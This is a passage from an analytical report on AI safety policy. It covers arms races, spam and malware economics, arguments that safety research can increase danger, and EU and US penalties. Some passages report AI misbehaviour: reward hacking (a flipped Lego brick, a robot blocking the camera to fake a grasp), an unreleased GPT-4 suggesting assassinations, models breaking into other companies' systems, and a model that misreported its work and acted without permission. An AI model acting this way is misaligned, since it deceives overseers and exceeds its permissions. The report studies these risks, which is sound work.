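Dynomight sees three ways a guardian AI could succeed against unrestrained rivals. It could prevent anyone from building a rival, it could start so far ahead that nobody catches up, or safety might not reduce performance at all. Preventing rivals would require people to give one system enormous power, and a head start may not last if others can copy the leaders within months.

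A fourth way may be to use far more resources than the attacker. If defenders would need at least *k* times the attacker's resources without safety restrictions, then restrictions that waste a fraction *t* of the defenders' resources raise that to *k*/(1 − *t*). With *k* = 3 and half of their resources wasted, they need at least six times as much as the attacker. A large group of governments and companies might well have that much more computing power than a single malicious developer.

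More computing power may not make up for less ability. A thousand average chess players cannot beat a grandmaster by working together, and a thousand restricted defensive systems might do no better against one much more capable system. They would have a better chance if that system also had to get past locked doors, DNA order screening and software with few remaining flaws, because these protections don't depend on outwitting it during an attack.

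## What do earlier arms races show?

Nobody can test a defence against a superintelligence yet, but states, companies and ordinary computer users have dealt with unrestrained opponents before. People who expect defence to fail often call AI an arms race, a phrase with two meanings that are relevant to different parts of their argument.

### Two meanings of "arms race"

"Arms race" originally meant a contest in which rivals build the same thing and each tries to have more of it or a better version. From 1897 to 1914, Britain and Germany each built more warships because the other did.

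In the other meaning of "arms race", attackers and defenders respond to each other with different tools. Email providers filter spam, for example, and spammers change their messages to get past the filters. Biologists use the term this way for parasites and their hosts.

Companies that compete to release the best model, and governments that want their country to lead, are rivals building the same thing. Their behaviour matters for the competitive version of the sceptic's argument. The fifth premise is about contests between attackers and defenders, such as hackers and the people who patch software. A country could be years behind in building AI and still defend itself well in this second kind of contest, for example with excellent spam filters.

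A state that arms to defend itself can start an arms race. In what is called the security dilemma, its neighbour feels less safe and arms too, and both may end up in more danger although neither wanted a war.

Even a purely defensive weapon may have this effect. Suppose two countries have 1,000 nuclear missiles each, and one builds interceptors that stop 90 per cent of incoming missiles. If its rival fires all 1,000, 100 still get through, so the interceptors do little against a first strike. But if the country with interceptors strikes first and destroys 900 missiles on the ground, its rival can fire only 100 back, and ten get through. The rival may therefore see the interceptors as preparation for an attack and build more missiles.

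Most external defences against AI are unlikely to alarm anyone like this. A country that filters spam or tests its waste water for new viruses doesn't threaten its neighbours. Searching for software flaws is more ambiguous, because a government that finds one can get it patched or use it to spy. The dilemma is probably worst for AGI. When Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, officials in Beijing may conclude they need to hurry.

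The political scientist Charles Glaser argues that a state which only wants security may be right to join an arms race if attack is easier than defence, even though many arms races wasted money, damaged relations and made war more likely.

### Nuclear weapons

The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. By the mid-1980s the world had roughly 70,000 warheads, nearly all of them American or Soviet. The extra warheads gave either country little usable advantage, because each could still destroy the other after being attacked.

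A smaller state may gain more by ignoring the rules than by following them. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its nuclear weapons probably make an invasion less likely, although sanctions have helped keep it poor.

Defence against missiles achieved little. In 1972 the two superpowers signed a treaty limiting their interceptors, largely for the reason in the example above. The arms race was contained by fear of retaliation and by other treaties, which each side could check by counting missile silos from satellites. The world still has about 12,000 nuclear warheads. Luck also played a part, since there were several false alarms.

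Deterrence has no effect on a saboteur who wants to die, and it also fails if the victim doesn't know whom to retaliate against. Victims can usually tell where a missile came from, but they may not know who was responsible for a cyberattack or an engineered virus.

Unlike AI, warheads also have no commercial use and cannot be downloaded. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a weapon. It predicts many separate AI races, some involving violent groups, instead of a single military one. A country would therefore lose far more by giving up AI than by giving up some of its warheads.

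### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are the closest case to the sceptic's argument, because one side accepted a limit that the other secretly ignored. The United States renounced them in 1969, and a 1972 convention banned countries from developing or stockpiling them but provided for no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

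The Soviet Union seems to have gained very little from its secret biological weapons. Weapons can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about them, and there is no good evidence that it used them in a war after 1972. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 Soviet citizens, and the authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

Defence had almost nothing to do with what happened to the Soviet biological weapons programme. Western governments did not learn how large it was until a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and ordered an end to it. Some former Soviet scientists said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, so the security dilemma persisted despite the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which was meant to remove it.

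For about 20 years, the ban on biological weapons restrained only those who chose to obey it, which largely fits the sceptic's first premise. But most states never built such weapons. One reason is that germs are slow, unpredictable and dangerous to the army that uses them. AI has fewer of these drawbacks, so governments have less reason to give it up.

Cheating may be just as hard to detect with AI. Equipment for making vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a customer-service chatbot or a hacking tool. The Soviet programme needed a large staff, any of whom might defect, but a few people adapting an open-weight model could keep their work secret much more easily.

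### Spam

Sending spam is so cheap that a spammer can profit even if almost everybody ignores it. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how many people respond. They infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely) that was already advertising an online pharmacy. They changed the links in some of its emails to lead to a harmless copy of the shop.

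Over 26 days, the infected computers tried to send almost 350 million of these emails. Mail servers accepted about 83 million. The copied shop received 10,522 visits, not counting automated ones, and 28 visitors tried to place orders totaling $2,731.88.

Storm's spam produced one order for every 12.4 million emails, or about $8 in sales per million. Hiring someone to send spam cost almost $80 per million emails, and the spammer probably had to share the revenue with the pharmacy. Anyone who paid for delivery would have needed about 20 times as many orders to break even. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's owners made a profit by advertising their own business.

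The 2008 paper "Spamalytics" estimates that its researchers saw about 1.5 per cent of the Storm botnet. If the rest of the botnet made sales at the same rate all year, the total would be roughly $3.5 million. This figure is based on attempted purchases, because the researchers' copy of the shop showed an error at checkout. They warn against applying their rates to other campaigns.

Spam filters did very well. Only about seven in 100,000 of the pharmacy emails sent to the researchers' own Gmail accounts reached the inbox, and none did at Hotmail. Gmail now blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*. If one spam email in 1,000 got through, about 14 million would reach inboxes each day. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* puts Gmail's users at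 over 2.5 billion, so each would get one about every six months on average. But Google has an interest in reporting a high block rate, and it can't count spam that neither its software nor its users recognise.

This protection was expensive for everyone except the spammers. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Spammers would have had no reason to continue if they had expected to bear even a fiftieth of the harm. The defenders could afford these costs because they were much richer than the spammers.

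The contest between spammers and email providers never ended, because the spammers kept adapting. When providers blocked addresses known for spam, spammers switched to botnets. When filters began to detect the text of spam, spammers wrote software that varied each message. Kanich and colleagues think this changed how spammers work but didn't change the overall problem much.

Fake Twitter accounts show how quickly attackers can recover. Researchers bought about 120,000 of them from 27 sellers for roughly $5,000, and used them to help Twitter find and suspend millions more. Right after the suspensions, 90 per cent of newly bought accounts did not work on arrival. Two weeks later the figure was 50 per cent.

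Defenders also found that a handful of banks handled the payments for 95 per cent of the drugs, counterfeit goods and software that spam advertised. This was a weak point because a spammer can reword an email in seconds but needs longer to find a new bank.

AI could weaken the filters' main advantage, which is that they process millions of similar messages. A fraudster can now have a model write a different email to each victim, and a tailored email may also persuade more people. In 2008, persuading 20 times as many people could have let even spammers who paid for delivery cover their costs. Payment checks would work as before, since the money still has to reach the fraudster.

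### Malware

Storm also sent emails meant to infect more computers. They were disguised as notices of an electronic postcard from a friend and offered software to view it. Kanich and colleagues replaced the software with a harmless program and found that 316 people ran it, out of almost 84 million targeted. This success rate, about one in 265,000, was 47 times the pharmacy's. They estimated that the whole botnet could gain between 3,500 and 8,500 computers a day this way. Within a few days, several antivirus companies had begun to flag the researchers' harmless program.

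Defenders have never got rid of malware, partly because people install patches late. In May 2017, a program called WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers and demanded a ransom, even though Microsoft had published a patch two months earlier. The attack disrupted hospitals across England. The next month NotPetya, an attack that Western governments blamed on the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. American officials put the damage at about $10 billion.

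Criminals still make money from malware, and governments still use it. Companies keep backups, buy insurance and absorb the remaining losses. Nobody chose this level of harm, but few people would give up computers to avoid it.

Societies can tolerate these losses because most victims recover and relatively few people have had the skill to mount a serious attack. AI particularly threatens the second condition, since the low cost of OpenAI's Linux attacks suggests that this skill is becoming cheap to buy.

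### What decided the outcomes

| | Damage from one success | Speed of adaptation | Visibility | Number of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A city | Years | Satellites can count silos | A few states |
| Biological weapons | Possibly an epidemic | Years | Easy to hide | A few states, rarely a small group |
| Spam | Usually a few dollars | Days | Every message reaches a defender | Many |
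| Malware | From one computer to billions of dollars | Days to months | Often hidden until it does damage | Many |

The damage a single successful attack could do seems to have mattered most. A filter that misses one email in 1,000 is excellent. But if 100 groups tried to start a pandemic, and each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of getting past the defences, the chance of a pandemic would be almost 10 per cent.

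Email providers could also improve their filters by studying the spam that users reported, which is not an option with pandemics.

Treaties helped limit arms races when there were few parties and each could see roughly what weapons the others had. Treaties did not stop the Soviet biological weapons programme, which was easy to hide, and a treaty among spammers would be impractical because they are numerous and hard to identify.

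AI does not match any one of these cases. AI phishing resembles spam and AI hacking resembles malware, so both may cause continuing losses that most people can live with, unless attacks become much larger or defenders fall further behind. As with nuclear weapons, only a few companies and states can train the most capable models, but outsiders have more trouble seeing what those models can do. An AI system that helped people make pathogens would be the worst combination, because it could give many attackers a weapon that previously only a few states could build. The 2025 trial with novices suggests that models had not done this by then.

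The four cases may also make defence look more effective than it is, because people can only study contests that humanity survived.

### Does talk of a race create one?

Some critics argue that calling AI development a race makes it more dangerous. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the risks of this language from those of an actual race. They worry that developers will cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict will become more likely. They suggest describing AI development in ways that encourage collaboration.

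A race could happen even if everyone is sensible. If it is a trust dilemma, a politician who tells voters that China is racing can give both China and the politician's own country a reason to race.

During the Cold War, in the late 1950s, many Americans believed in a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles, and the United States spent heavily to close it. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had only a few such missiles, fewer than the United States had.

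CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) makes a similar criticism of AI policy. It argues that the idea of an AI arms race rests on a mistaken view of the risks and creates new ones, and that falling behind is not the real danger for each country. In a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Holland Michel (2023) disputes four common policy assumptions, including that AI development is a race among states. He warns that the further an assumption is from the facts, the more likely policies based on it are to do harm.

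One reply is that the competition is real, whatever we call it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves accept that the language of a race reflects real changes in strategy, such as companies competing for a limited number of researchers and China announcing that it wants to lead the world in AI.

The evidence of rivalry between the United States and China has grown since then. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China, partly to keep them from the Chinese military and partly to preserve an American lead. China, which already had a policy of using civilian technology for its armed forces, has put more money into making its own chips. The export controls may be a case of the security dilemma, since each government can describe its actions as defensive. In 2025 the Trump administration began cutting regulation to speed up AI development. Chinese companies now make some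 of the best open-weight models, a few months behind the leading American ones.

Spending is harder to interpret. One estimate puts American investment in AI at over $700 billion in 2026 alone, and Chinese investment at $200 billion over the past decade. These figures cover different periods and may not count the same things. Much of the American money also comes from companies building data centres to serve customers, and they would probably compete for those customers even if China had no AI industry.

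So different language probably would not end the competition. The critics have a stronger case that language affects how governments compete, although that is hard to measure. The rivalry has not ruled out cooperation, since the two governments agreed in 2026 to hold talks about AI.

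## Can safety research make the danger greater?

The sceptic's five premises imply, at most, that safety research is useless against people who ignore it. Some critics go further and claim that it makes the world more dangerous. They have at least four arguments for this, and a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

### Careful laboratories fall behind

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* rests on four premises:

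1. Laboratories with more capable AI improve it faster.
2. Cautious laboratories improve their AI more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless laboratories are more likely to kill everyone.
4. Without a strong campaign for regulation, cautious laboratories will adopt more of the safety standards that outside researchers propose than reckless ones will.

The post's author compares three futures. In the first, which the author thinks is the present one, safety research is strong but policy is weak. Researchers keep showing that more safeguards are necessary, but only cautious laboratories adopt them. Investors move to the reckless laboratories, which use their better systems to build the next ones, and the cautious laboratories become almost irrelevant. In the second, research and policy are both weak. Cautious laboratories take only a few precautions and stay close enough to the reckless ones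 for luck or a breakthrough to put them ahead. In the third, both are strong, and enforced rules slow everybody down. The author concludes that safety research without regulation is worse than having neither, because the first future is the worst of the three.

Suppose a cautious laboratory and a reckless one start with equally capable AI, and the reckless one doubles its AI's capability every 4 months. If extra safeguards lengthen the cautious laboratory's doubling time to 4.8 months, after two years it will have doubled five times and its rival six, so the rival's AI will be twice as capable. If lighter safeguards lengthen the doubling time to only 4.2 months, the rival's AI will be about 1.2 times as capable, and the cautious laboratory will be about five weeks behind instead of four months. If premise 1 is true, both gaps would grow faster.

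Safety research can reduce the overall risk of catastrophe even if it makes a cautious laboratory less likely to lead. Suppose there are two laboratories, one cautious and one reckless, and only the leader's AI can cause a catastrophe. Without the research, each is equally likely to lead, and the risk is 20 per cent if the cautious one leads and 30 per cent if the reckless one does, or 25 per cent overall. If the research cuts the cautious laboratory's risk to 5 per cent, the overall risk rises only if that laboratory's chance of leading falls below 20 per cent. If the reckless laboratory also adopts a few of the results and its risk falls to 27 per cent, the cautious one's chance of leading would have to fall below about 9 per cent for the overall risk to rise.

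These numbers are invented, but they show how much it can matter whether reckless laboratories adopt even a little safety research. The post's author admits that even the worst laboratories might adopt enough of it to become safer than a typical laboratory would otherwise have been, but thinks financial incentives make this unlikely.

The author calls premise 2 "perhaps the weakest". The case for it is that safety tests use computing power, a failed test may force a laboratory to retrain its model, and a cautious laboratory may turn down profitable contracts. The post's example is Anthropic, which clashed with the US Defense Department. The government designated the company a supply chain risk, which stopped federal contractors from using its products.

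The author lists most of the reasons why caution might not slow a laboratory down. One is that reckless laboratories may have accidents that force them to undo their work. In the example, accidents that set the reckless laboratory back four months over two years would wipe out its lead, and five weeks would be enough if the cautious laboratory took lighter precautions. OpenAI lost several weeks of training in 2026 after its models broke into other companies' systems, so setbacks of that size are realistic. The author replies that an advanced AI might hide its faults until it was too late to learn from them.

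Businesses may also prefer a careful supplier, for instance to avoid data leaks, but a company that protects its customers' data may still be careless about catastrophes. Investors may prefer careful laboratories too, but the author argues that if they did, they would already be paying for more safety research and pressing for stricter rules.

The post concedes that the leading laboratories have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety. It gives reasons to expect this to change but no evidence that the change has begun.

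Even if all four premises are true, the argument applies only to safety research that persuades careful people to adopt safeguards that slow their work and does nothing to reduce the delay. Research that reduces the delay shortens the cautious laboratory's doubling time from 4.8 months towards 4.2, and so narrows the gap.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues only that extra effort now does more good in advocacy than in research. It estimates that American AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. Someone could accept that advocacy deserves more people without believing that the research does any harm.

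### Obedient systems serve bad masters

Alignment research can help a saboteur, who wants an obedient AI system as much as anyone does. Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, develops this worry for language agents, which combine a language model with text files that record the agent's goals, beliefs and plans in ordinary sentences.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini recommended language agents as a safer kind of AI. A developer usually has to turn a goal into a numerical reward, and the system may find a way to earn the reward without achieving the goal. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for raising the underside of the red brick. The system earned the reward by flipping the red brick upside down. A language agent can take its goal in plain English, and people can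 read its plans.

Yum grants all this and argues from it:

1. Language agents make it easier to align AI with people's intentions.
2. They therefore make it easier to align AI with harmful intentions.
3. Harmful systems therefore become more likely, and language agents will probably do more harm than good.

The first two steps are hard to deny. In support of the third, Yum points out that some harms are permanent, such as human extinction from an engineered weapon, while no benefit lasts forever. An AI that detects cancer must pass tests and win approval before hospitals use it, whereas criminals can use AI immediately. Benefits also usually take continuous work to maintain, while harm is easy to cause and hard to undo.

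He also thinks that making an AI's plans readable could embolden people who want to misuse it. An organisation that wanted AI to help it make a biological weapon might hesitate for fear of an accident. If its members could read what the system was planning, they might feel safe enough to go ahead, even if the reassurance was false.

Yum tabulates the good and bad outcomes of well-aligned AI and judges that the bad ones outweigh the good. Kirk-Giannini replies in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that Yum should count only the difference alignment makes to each outcome. Many of the bad outcomes, such as wider surveillance, depend on advances that will happen whether or not anyone solves alignment.

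The table also omits the outcome that alignment is supposed to prevent, a catastrophe caused by an AI that nobody controls. Yum argues that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, citing translation software that mangled a name. Kirk-Giannini answers that people who worry about misalignment are thinking of much more advanced systems, which could pursue the wrong goal very competently.

Kirk-Giannini's reply seems right about the overall balance. In the example near the start of this report, the risk from malicious developers would have to more than double to cancel the gain from making careful developers safer, and Yum gives no reason to expect a rise that large. But the reply does not refute the first half of Yum's third step, since alignment could reduce the total risk and still make malicious people more dangerous.

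If safety research makes AI more reliable, the added danger from people who misuse it depends on whether unreliability is what holds them back. Unreliability hardly hinders a fraudster, whose chatbot already writes the messages he asks for. A more truthful model would have been more useful to the hackers who misused Claude in 2025. Reliability might matter most to someone who wants an AI to carry out a long and dangerous project on its own, and who could die if the project went wrong.

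Yum does not recommend giving up language agents. He concludes that people need separate measures against dangerous systems and against dangerous users.

Alignment can increase the danger when an AI's principal, the person or organisation it serves, would use it to do harm. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem and give the example of a totalitarian government that uses well-aligned AI for mass surveillance. If the principal is a company that wants to prevent harm, alignment reduces the danger, because the system becomes better at refusing malicious customers.

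OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible, and only then to be harmless. Guest and colleagues quote a tester who used the model before its harmlessness training and pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow AI down. The model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and gave names. OpenAI never meant to release that version, but a malicious developer can leave out the harmlessness training.

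Their main remedies are to keep malicious people away from large computing clusters and the weights of powerful models, to punish misuse, and to strengthen society's defences. They consider protecting the weights more important than preventing people from training their own models, because in 2023 someone who had a model's weights could remove most of its safety features for only hundreds of dollars. None of these remedies is alignment research, which supports Yum's view that the two dangers need different measures.

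Some AI researchers hold that no technical advance is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who receives it and how they use it. An obedient coding assistant can help someone build a dangerous AI, and a truthful model can answer that person's questions. Tools for understanding a model's inner workings may help its developer improve it faster. These examples plausibly show that safety research can do harm, but not how often or how badly. Someone who publishes a result still needs to consider who is likely to use it.

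Safety research can also speed up AI development for all developers, careful or not. Guest and colleagues mention a method that lets models handle longer texts. Its inventors wrote that it "would not have been possible" without ideas from research on models' inner workings. Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidental discoveries matter much, because so many people are already trying to make AI more capable. Suppose ten equally productive researchers work on capability for each one who works on safety. Even if all the safety research turned out to be capability research, progress would be only 10 per cent faster.

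But a single technique can matter far more than a head count suggests. Training on human feedback, which made language models much more useful, began partly as safety research. Publicity about the danger may have had an even greater effect. According to Guest and colleagues, concern about large-scale risks was part of why people founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Safe enough to sell

A company would not release a system so unreliable that it would probably ruin the company. Safety research might make the system reliable enough for the company to risk releasing it, while leaving it too dangerous for everyone else. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley problem.

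Suppose a release would earn the developer £1 billion and bring other people £1 billion in benefits. A disaster would cost the developer £4 billion and society as a whole, including the developer, £100 billion. On average, the developer gains from a release if the risk of disaster is below 25 per cent, but society gains only if the risk is below 2 per cent.

| Risk of disaster | Does the developer release the system? | Average result for society |
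|---|---|---|
| 40% | No | No gain or loss |
| 10% | Yes | Loss of £8 billion |
| 1% | Yes | Gain of £1 billion |

In the example, research that cuts the risk from 40 to 10 per cent leaves society £8 billion worse off, even though the system is four times safer. Further research that cuts the risk to 1 per cent leaves society better off than if no research had been done. The example is therefore a reason to stop research only if the further reduction is impossible or will come too late, and nobody can prevent a release in the meantime.

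OpenAI may have been near the edge of such a valley when it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which misreported its own work and acted without permission. Slightly better alignment training might have made the model good enough to sell, but outsiders can't tell whether it would also have been safe enough for the public.

Guest and colleagues suggest that governments could keep developers out of the valley by requiring a licence for risky systems. They also mention a "windfall clause", a developer's promise to give away profits above some very high level. In the example, halving the developer's profit this way would lower the risk it was willing to take from 25 to 12.5 per cent, still far above 2 per cent. They also want fewer organisations to be able to release dangerous systems on their own authority. Stronger security would help by stopping reckless developers from stealing models.

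All this assumes that the developer knows the risk, but safety work can hide it. Guest and colleagues describe a robot being trained to grasp objects while human judges watched through a camera. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding the object. If the true risk in the example is 10 per cent but the tests suggest 1 per cent, even a developer who cared about every victim would release the system. Making the developer pay for the harm would not help, because it would expect to pay for so little harm.

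A safeguard may also work on today's systems and give people false confidence about later ones. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved badly enough to draw press coverage. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have prevented much of this with existing methods, and that it may have been good for the world that the company did not. The episode did little harm, and it alerted people to a problem that those methods might not solve in more powerful systems.

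A safety policy can't depend on hoping for embarrassing failures, and they do not propose one that does. They want outside auditors to test dangerous systems, and researchers to say whether a method is likely to work on more capable models. They also want developers to remain able to withdraw a system after release, which is possible if it runs on the company's own computers.

Guest and colleagues are confident that people can reduce these problems enough to make alignment work very beneficial overall, though they base this on judgement rather than calculation. They list the four problems in rough order of expected harm, from most to least: faster AI progress, false confidence, the dangerous valley and the bad principal. They do not defend this order. Several of their remedies need governments to act, so their conclusion is weaker where governments do not.

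### The higher fall

In *AI Safety* (2024), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks a bystander for chalk, which will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall. The bystander should refuse, because the climber would only break a few bones if she fell now but might die if she fell from higher up.

They apply the same reasoning to AI:

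1. A safety failure is certain to happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power that we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues offer this argument partly as a puzzle, and invite readers who dislike the conclusion to decide which premise to reject. They do not extend the argument to safety measures in general, since sterilising a scalpel, for example, does not lead to more dangerous scalpels.

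Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety can keep ahead of growing danger. First, safety measures depend on fallible things, such as programmers, regulators and off switches. Second, perfect safety requires precision, but a powerful system can do damage by acting at random. Third, if people use AI itself to improve safety, the balance between protection and danger will fluctuate, and a single period when danger is ahead may be enough for disaster.

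A constant risk makes failure almost certain eventually. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand years is over 99.9 per cent. The timescale also matters in a related debate. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer one critic partly by pointing out that they are considering thousands of years.

The risk of failure need not stay constant. If it starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every year, the chance that a failure ever happens is about 2 per cent. The risk can fall like this even if every safeguard is fallible, because safeguards can back each other up. If three safeguards each fail once in a hundred times, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million times. But one clever system might defeat all three in the same way, so we can't assume that failure is avoidable.

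We can see how much depends on this with a simple model. Suppose AI doubles in power every year for ten years, and the harm a failure would do also doubles, from 1 unit in the first year to 512 in the tenth. The table gives the average harm over the ten years.

| Chance of a failure each year | Harm if the first failure ends AI development | Harm if development continues after each failure |
|---|---|---|
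| 50% | 5 | 512 |
| 10% | 45 | 102 |
| 1% | 9.4 | 10.2 |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Mediocre safety measures can be worse than hardly any, as a numerical example of the climbing argument shows. If the first failure ends AI development, cutting the annual risk of failure from 50 to 10 per cent raises the average harm over ten years from 5 units to 45. Cutting the risk to 0.1 per cent reduces the average harm to 1 unit, because there will probably be no failure in that time.

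The result also depends on how long the danger keeps growing. Over twenty years, the average harm would be 10 units with a 50 per cent annual risk and about 1,030 with a 0.1 per cent annual risk. At some point, however, a failure would kill everyone, and the harm could hardly grow much further. After that, safety measures would only delay the failure, which benefits the people alive in the meantime.

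The climbing argument fails if development continues after each failure, because every improvement in safety then reduces the total harm. Refusing the climber chalk protects her only if a small fall makes her give up. AI companies paused some of their training after the failures of 2026 and then resumed it. But nobody died in those incidents, and a disaster that killed 10,000 people might stop development for much longer.

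Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar objection. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. If we do, the first successful attack will be worse, because it will hit the town, but we should still save the village. They agree, but reply that AI differs because nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen anyway. For example, a superintelligence might ignore us. But the more doubtful a later disaster is, the less certain their own first premise becomes.

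They add that safety might make the worst disaster happen sooner, because an AI that seems safe attracts more investment. This worry is reasonable, but it is about the speed of development and could be false even if the rest of the argument were true.

They also make two concessions that matter for external defences. They do not object to ordinary measures to limit damage, such as developing antiviral drugs against a virus that an AI is about to spread, unless these encourage people to build more powerful AI. And they accept that it might be a good idea to fix handles to the rock, which would help the climber up but also let her catch herself. Screening DNA orders or testing waste water does little to make AI more powerful, so the climbing argument barely applies to either.

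A commenter on a forum post about *AI Safety* objected that the paper overlooks the main proposal of some safety advocates, which is to pause or halt AI development. Another commenter admitted that the paper's argument does apply to his own proposed alignment methods. Both may be right, because the argument covers only measures that let development go further than it otherwise would, which a pause would not do.

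### Who gains most from each kind of research

All four arguments are more convincing for some kinds of research than for others. The table ranks several kinds by how much they help a malicious developer compared with everyone else, from most to least. The ranking is our own rough judgement, based on the evidence in this report.

| Kind of research | What a malicious developer gains | What everyone else gains |
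|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow instructions | As much as anyone | More useful systems and fewer accidents |
| Finding software flaws automatically | New ways to attack, until people install the patches | Safer software, if people install them quickly |
| Studying models' inner workings | More confidence in his own system | A chance to detect deception |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Some help in choosing a model | Warning before a release |
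| Training models to refuse | Nothing | Protection from malicious customers |
| Filtering dangerous knowledge from training data | Less than nothing, if he starts from a filtered model | Models that are harder to misuse |
| Screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks | Less than nothing | Protection from everyone's systems |

Guest and colleagues rank research by how much it reduces large-scale risks compared with how much it increases the usefulness of AI systems. Their examples of work that may rank well include making AI systems honest, stopping them from seeking unnecessary power, and detecting unusual behaviour. Some of their reviewers disagreed with the examples.

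Research that does more to prevent accidents can also be more useful to a saboteur. Research on honesty may prevent many accidents at careful companies, but a saboteur also wants a system that tells him the truth. Honesty research is still worth doing if accidents are the larger danger. Refusal training gives a saboteur nothing, but it also does little to prevent accidents.

Researchers can limit the danger by choosing who sees their results. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some findings only with people who are building safeguards, and AI companies already do something similar when they give approved defenders early access to tools that find software flaws. But other scientists can't check secret results or build on them, so Guest and colleagues think secrecy will often be the wrong choice. Secrecy would make little sense for most work on detecting outbreaks, because detection protects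 more people when more laboratories know how to do it.

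## Can laws and control of access restrain developers who do not restrain themselves?

The sceptic's third premise assumes that developers can keep the profits they make by causing harm. A government can change that by fining companies that skip safety tests. It can also make chips and model weights harder to get for people whom fines would not deter.

### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters a developer who cares about money if

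*pF* > *g*,

where *g* is the gain from breaking a rule, *F* is what the offender would lose if punished, and *p* is the chance that the authorities find the offender and make him pay. A fine of £10 million with a one in five chance of having to pay it deters anyone who would gain less than £2 million.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, under the EU's AI Act. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, or about eleven days' sales. If the company thought it had an even chance of paying that, and considered nothing but the fine, it would skip a required test if doing so gained it more than €300 million.

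The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market. If the company makes a fifth of its sales in Europe, losing them for a year would cost it €4 billion in revenue, nearly seven times the maximum fine.

An even chance of detecting a violation may be optimistic, because the European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). But employees can also expose a violation, and the Commission's AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

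The same arithmetic gives a very different result for a malicious developer who hides. On 2 December 2026 the EU banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for a company, up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The average nudify site in Indicator's analysis takes in about $420,000 a year, so €35 million is more than 80 times that. If the operator could pay that much, a little more than a 1 per cent chance of being fined would make the expected fine equal to a year's revenue.

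But he can't pay the fine, and he may use a false name, take payment in cryptocurrency and live where no European court can reach him. That makes *p* close to zero, so a larger fine would do little to deter him. A court also can't punish a saboteur who dies in his own attack.

A company also cannot lose more in lawsuits than it is worth. Suppose a company worth £10 billion runs a one in 1,000 risk of causing £1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is £1 billion, but the company's expected loss is only £10 million. Liability can therefore make a travel agency careful with its chatbot and still leave a developer far too willing to risk an epidemic. The authorities need to intervene before harm on that scale happens.

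### The rules for companies in December 2026

| Rules | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Document the model and summarise its training data; for the riskiest models, also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents | 3% of turnover or €15 million | The Commission has sent requests for information |
| EU ban on nudify systems | Keep such systems off the EU market | 7% of turnover or €35 million | Applies from 2 December 2026 |
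| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Hire an outside auditor, set internal controls, have a board committee review them | None | First deadline is 31 December 2026 |

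The fines under American state laws are tiny for the companies they cover. When Anthropic went public, it raised about 80,000 times the maximum fine for a first violation. These laws probably work mainly through publicity, because customers, journalists and courts can hold a company to a safety plan it has published.

European enforcement has only just started. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office had been very cooperative until August. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of the riskiest models.

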